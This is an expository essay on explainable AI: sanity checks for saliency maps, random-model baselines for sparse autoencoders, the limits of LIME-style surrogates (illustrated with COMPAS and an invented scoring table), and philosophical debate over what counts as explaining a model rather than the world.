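A guided backpropagation map may therefore describe the edges in a photograph well, but it does not explain why the network answered "bird" and not "dog". The problem seems to come from altering the gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that left the gradients unaltered were sensitive to scrambling.

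### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. If a picture contains only a digit, trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and a correct heat map would highlight it for both. They therefore made pictures in which only one part mattered. In one experiment, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both objects for an untrained one.

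This disproves the general claim that such maps are independent of the model. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

The scoring is also open to question. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity, including one called SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that it contains the factor

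(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero too. A method that drew random dots and ignored the network would therefore get an excellent score. This favours gradient maps, which are noisy.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should not change completely when only the last layers are random. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that remains intact, and φ ignores the surface of a lake, then the whole network ignores it too, whatever g is. A correct map therefore leaves the lake blank both before and after the last layers are randomized. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how fast their maps change. But it does not justify guided backpropagation, because that method's maps stayed much the same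 even when Adebayo and colleagues had randomized every layer.

Yet guided backpropagation did well when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of a picture and recorded how the prediction changed. It identified the important areas better than several gradient methods that pass the scrambling test. This may be because classifiers often rely on the main object in a photograph, which also has prominent edges. A map of the edges could then highlight the right area without depending on the network.

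Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture to reduce noise. This narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second measures how much more disordered a map becomes after complete scrambling:

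(disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Random dots no longer do well, because they are just as disordered before as after. No method was consistently the best on this measure.

Researchers now treat the test mainly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. Papers that propose new methods still report the test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared maps from a trained and a scrambled network for 100 photographs and found an average correlation of 0.28. But for one of the methods proposed in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps made before and after the last three layers were scrambled had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those layers turn the network's activity into a choice of class, so these maps can show at most what the earlier layers respond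 to.

A converse test changes the network without changing what it computes, so a good explanation of Ŷ should stay the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this test to the gradients of a network's weights, which engineers use, for example, to decide which weights to remove.

### Random baselines for learned features

The same idea applies to sparse autoencoders, which divide a language model's activity into learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe what activated each feature, then measured how well the description identified the words that activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random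 models.

The descriptions of the random models may well have been correct. Most of their learned features responded to one or a few particular tokens, and "responds to this word" correctly explains such a feature's activity in terms of the model's inputs. But a good score does not show that the model has learned anything. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and the usual scores do not reflect this difference.

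Other measures separate trained models from random ones better. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model did better than those for a random one on most tests that use labelled examples, particularly at finding features for given concepts. Part of this advantage came from the model itself, since simple classifiers that read the activity directly, without an autoencoder, were right 94 per cent of the time for the trained model and 84 per cent for the random one.

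Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. A separate experiment used artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in this activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

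### A simpler model in place of the original

Many methods explain a model f with a surrogate model g that people can read. The best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which dates from 2016. It makes many altered copies z of the case in question, runs f on each, and chooses the g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g.

The weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes two typical results: a list of features with weights, and a picture in which all but the most important pixels are black.

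The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a surrogate can produce nearly the same outputs as the original model while computing them differently. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to the scores. Race contributed to this model's predictions even after allowing for age and criminal record, and ProPublica treated this as evidence of bias. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race at all. Its formula is secret, but the scores seemed to depend on age in a nonlinear way that ProPublica's model could not represent. Because age and race are correlated, race could have accounted for some of the effect of age that the model missed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* mentions a similar case, in which a poor explanation attributed a model's output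 to race although the model probably relied on age.

An invented score shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone under 30 gets 8 points and everyone else gets 2. The records contain people aged 20 and 60 from group A, and people aged 40 from group B. The surrogate

g = 8 − 0.15 × age + 3 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

reproduces every recorded score exactly:

| Person | Real score | Surrogate |
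|---|---|---|
| Group A, age 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Group A, age 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Group B, age 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Group B, age 20 (not in the records) | 8 | 5 |

The surrogate gives members of group A three extra points, although the real formula ignores group membership. LIME could reveal this mismatch because it would change the group in a copy of someone's record and run the real formula again. ProPublica could not run this test because the formula it was studying was secret.

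Rudin objects to the claim that race is an input that affects the score. The score can still be associated with race, just as the invented score is higher on average for group A. ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high risk. That finding does not depend on a surrogate.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes Rudin's general conclusion that "Explanations must be wrong." She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. This assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual explanation makes a much smaller claim, for instance that the model would have accepted an applicant if the applicant's income had been €5,000 higher. That claim can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly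 everything about the model.

Freiesleben and König take a similar view of simplifications in general. People want explanations to be simple, so no explanation can reproduce every aspect of a complicated model. In their view, methods that simplify are not wrong, because they "describe the formal aspects they describe". A developer may be able to fool LIME or SHAP, but not every method at once.

The reply is fair if the explanation includes the limits of its simplification. For a 20-year-old with the invented score, the weight LIME gives to age depends on which ages it tries. The score never changes between 15 and 25, so age gets a weight of zero, but over a range from 15 to 45 its weight is negative. Both weights are correct for their range, but neither is much use to a reader who does not know the range. On its own, the reply would also defend methods that do not explain the prediction.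 Guided backpropagation, for example, also describes something accurately, but it is a mistake to call the result an explanation of the prediction. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition raised the same problem, so the researchers tested what they found in it on the original model.

### Two meanings of "explanans"

Some researchers define the terms in a way that makes this mistake harder to notice. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a process of describing facts so that people understand them better. It calls the facts, such as the values of a network's gradients, the explanandum, and the output of the process the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* also uses "explanans" in this sense. Under this definition, the scrambling test checks whether the explanans changes.

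When the explanans is instead the factor that someone cites, a heat map is only a report about that factor and can be false. If a map highlights the outline of a bird but the network relied on the branch the bird was sitting on, the outline does not explain the prediction. Under the other definition, the map itself is the explanans, so any map the software produces counts as one.

The choice of explanandum matters too. A gradient map that accurately displays the gradients succeeds by the handbook's definition, but the gradients may not explain why the network answered "bird". Palacio and colleagues leave that question to a separate step, "interpretation", which gives the output a meaning in terms of the original task. Their scheme can therefore express the same doubt, but a reader who sees only the word "explanans" may assume that the gradients do explain the answer.

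### Can a model be too complex to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never prevents an explanation. They begin with Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model, in which we explain something by deducing it from a law and particular facts. The same conclusion still follows if we replace the law with many smaller laws that together imply that law. The new argument is harder to understand, but it is as much an explanation as the old one. Deducing a classification from a network's weights and the picture's pixel values would therefore explain the classification, however many weights there are. They make the same claim for three other accounts of explanation, including two that appeal to mechanisms.

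Páez replies that the claim is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the prediction, known or unknown, because every prediction has causes. It is false if it means that somebody can always give a true description of those causes. He gives three arguments that the claim is false in this second sense.

One argument is that the weights of a neural network interact in ways too complicated for people to connect them with the inputs. This is true of most networks, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had expressly distinguished whether something is an explanation from whether it is manageable. A list of a billion weights can explain Ŷ without helping anyone understand it.

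Páez also says that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would give equally good predictions. Training data often cannot determine the weights, as with the network for school grades, but a developer who has the model's file can read them. The argument therefore works only for outsiders, such as a customer refused by a secret scoring system.

His best argument is that a trained network is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded summaries of particular facts, whereas the weights describe one artificial object built for one purpose. This argument counts against the deductive version of the proposal but is weaker against Woodward's account, which requires only that changing the explanans would change the explanandum, and anyone who can run a network can check whether it does.

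Páez prefers to speak of "understandable AI" and judges understanding by how successfully someone can use a system. That is a reasonable goal, but it changes the standard, because a bank clerk may use credit scores successfully for years without being able to say why any applicant got the score they did.

### Causes, good reasons and tests

Even an understandable account may answer the wrong question. Freiesleben and König credit the philosopher Maya Krishnan with stressing the difference between causally explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives good reasons for a decision, while a causal explanation gives the actual ones. A tumour on a scan justifies a diagnosis of cancer, but a network may have made the diagnosis because of a mark left by the scanner. A heat map that outlines the tumour will convince a radiologist whether or not the network relied on the tumour.

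The reverse also happens. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a language model that chose protocols for brain scans. Heat maps made with integrated gradients highlighted words whose removal made the model perform much worse, but experts found that the maps often missed the medically decisive terms. The position paper concludes that the maps misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the removal test suggests that the highlighted words did matter to the model and were bad reasons for choosing a protocol, which would be worth knowing before using the model on patients.

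Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, question the idea that explanations lead to trust through justification. People may understand an explanation but find it a poor justification, and they may trust a system for its record without any explanation. Renftle and colleagues suggest asking which questions explanation algorithms can be used to answer. In their example, Alice's spam filter has just caught an email. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, how it distinguishes spam from other email, or what distinguishes spam from other email. Only the last question is about the world rather than the filter.

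They conclude that current algorithms can be used only to answer questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. This involves two separate tasks. One is to approximate a complicated function by a simple one. The other is to translate the raw input, perhaps a long string of zeros and ones, into attributes such as the sender's address. A simple function doesn't help Alice if it refers to the 4,000th digit of the string.

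This fits LIME well but is too narrow for the whole field. Influence functions explain a prediction in terms of the training data, without representing the model as a simpler function. Alice could, for example, use an algorithm to try to find which training emails led the filter to reject this one.

Boge and Mosig are more hopeful about questions that concern the world. They distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which explains models, from a broad one, which also covers using models to learn about the processes behind the data. In their example of the broad sense, from particle physics, researchers removed certain physical information from the data and found that a network could no longer do its task. This showed what information the network had been using, but not how it used it.

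Boge and Mosig argue that the outputs of XAI methods can help scientists explain real phenomena when they are part of a larger research process. They argue that these outputs, or the explanations they lead to, should then be testable like any other scientific explanation, because medicine and similar fields act on explanations and a mistake can do harm. For example, if LIME repeatedly highlights one region of cells in images of diseased tissue, biologists could propose a mechanism and test it in the laboratory.

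A successful laboratory test would support the mechanism, but it would not show that LIME had described the model correctly, because a misleading heat map can lead researchers to a true hypothesis by luck. The claim about the model has to be tested separately, for example by changing the highlighted region and running the model again.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which Saleh Afroogh wrote with nearly 50 colleagues, is much less hopeful. Its central claim is that XAI "by default" explains the model and not the world. It sorts explanations into four types, paraphrased here:

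| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Type 1: correctly identifies a cause within the model | Type 3: correctly identifies a cause within the model, but wrongly implies that it is also a cause in the world |
| **Correlational** | Type 2: wrongly presents a correlation within the model as a cause | Type 4: presents a correlation within the model as an explanation of the world |

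In the pneumonia case, "the asthma input lowered this score" is type 1, and "asthma protects people with pneumonia" is type 3. Only type 1 is free of error. Afroogh and colleagues accept that XAI could limit itself to explaining models but doubt that it does. Companies offer these methods to doctors and investors to support real decisions, and words such as "reason" and "decision factor" encourage people to think of causes in the world.

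They also argue more generally that a scientific field has to be grounded in real-world facts, and that since XAI presents itself as a scientific field, its explanations must be grounded in such facts too. This does not show that the explanandum must be Y, because a trained model is also a real object, and how its output changes when an input changes is a fact that anyone with access can test.

The table has no place for a correct statement about the world, which conflicts with Freiesleben and colleagues' argument for property descriptors. Their curve for the Portuguese schools estimates pupils' average mathematics grades, which is a statement about Y. It becomes type 4 only if somebody presents the association as explaining why pupils do well. The phrase "by default" allows for such descriptors, because researchers have to design them to answer a question about the world. The remaining disagreement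 is over how often real models are accurate enough for these descriptors to work.

Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify what AI systems produce, instead of giving explanations to end users. They compare this to prescribing paracetamol, which doctors have done safely for decades without fully understanding how the drug works. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

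Boge and Mosig use a medical example to argue the opposite. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cure scurvy, and from the 1790s the British navy gave them to its sailors. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. The discovery of vitamin C in the twentieth century explained the failures. Boiling the juice, keeping it in copper, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all made the remedy less effective.

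Certification can show that a remedy or a model works under the conditions of the test. It helps less when those conditions change and nobody knows which of them mattered. The pneumonia models, for example, would have passed an accuracy test but become dangerous once hospitals used them to send asthmatics home.
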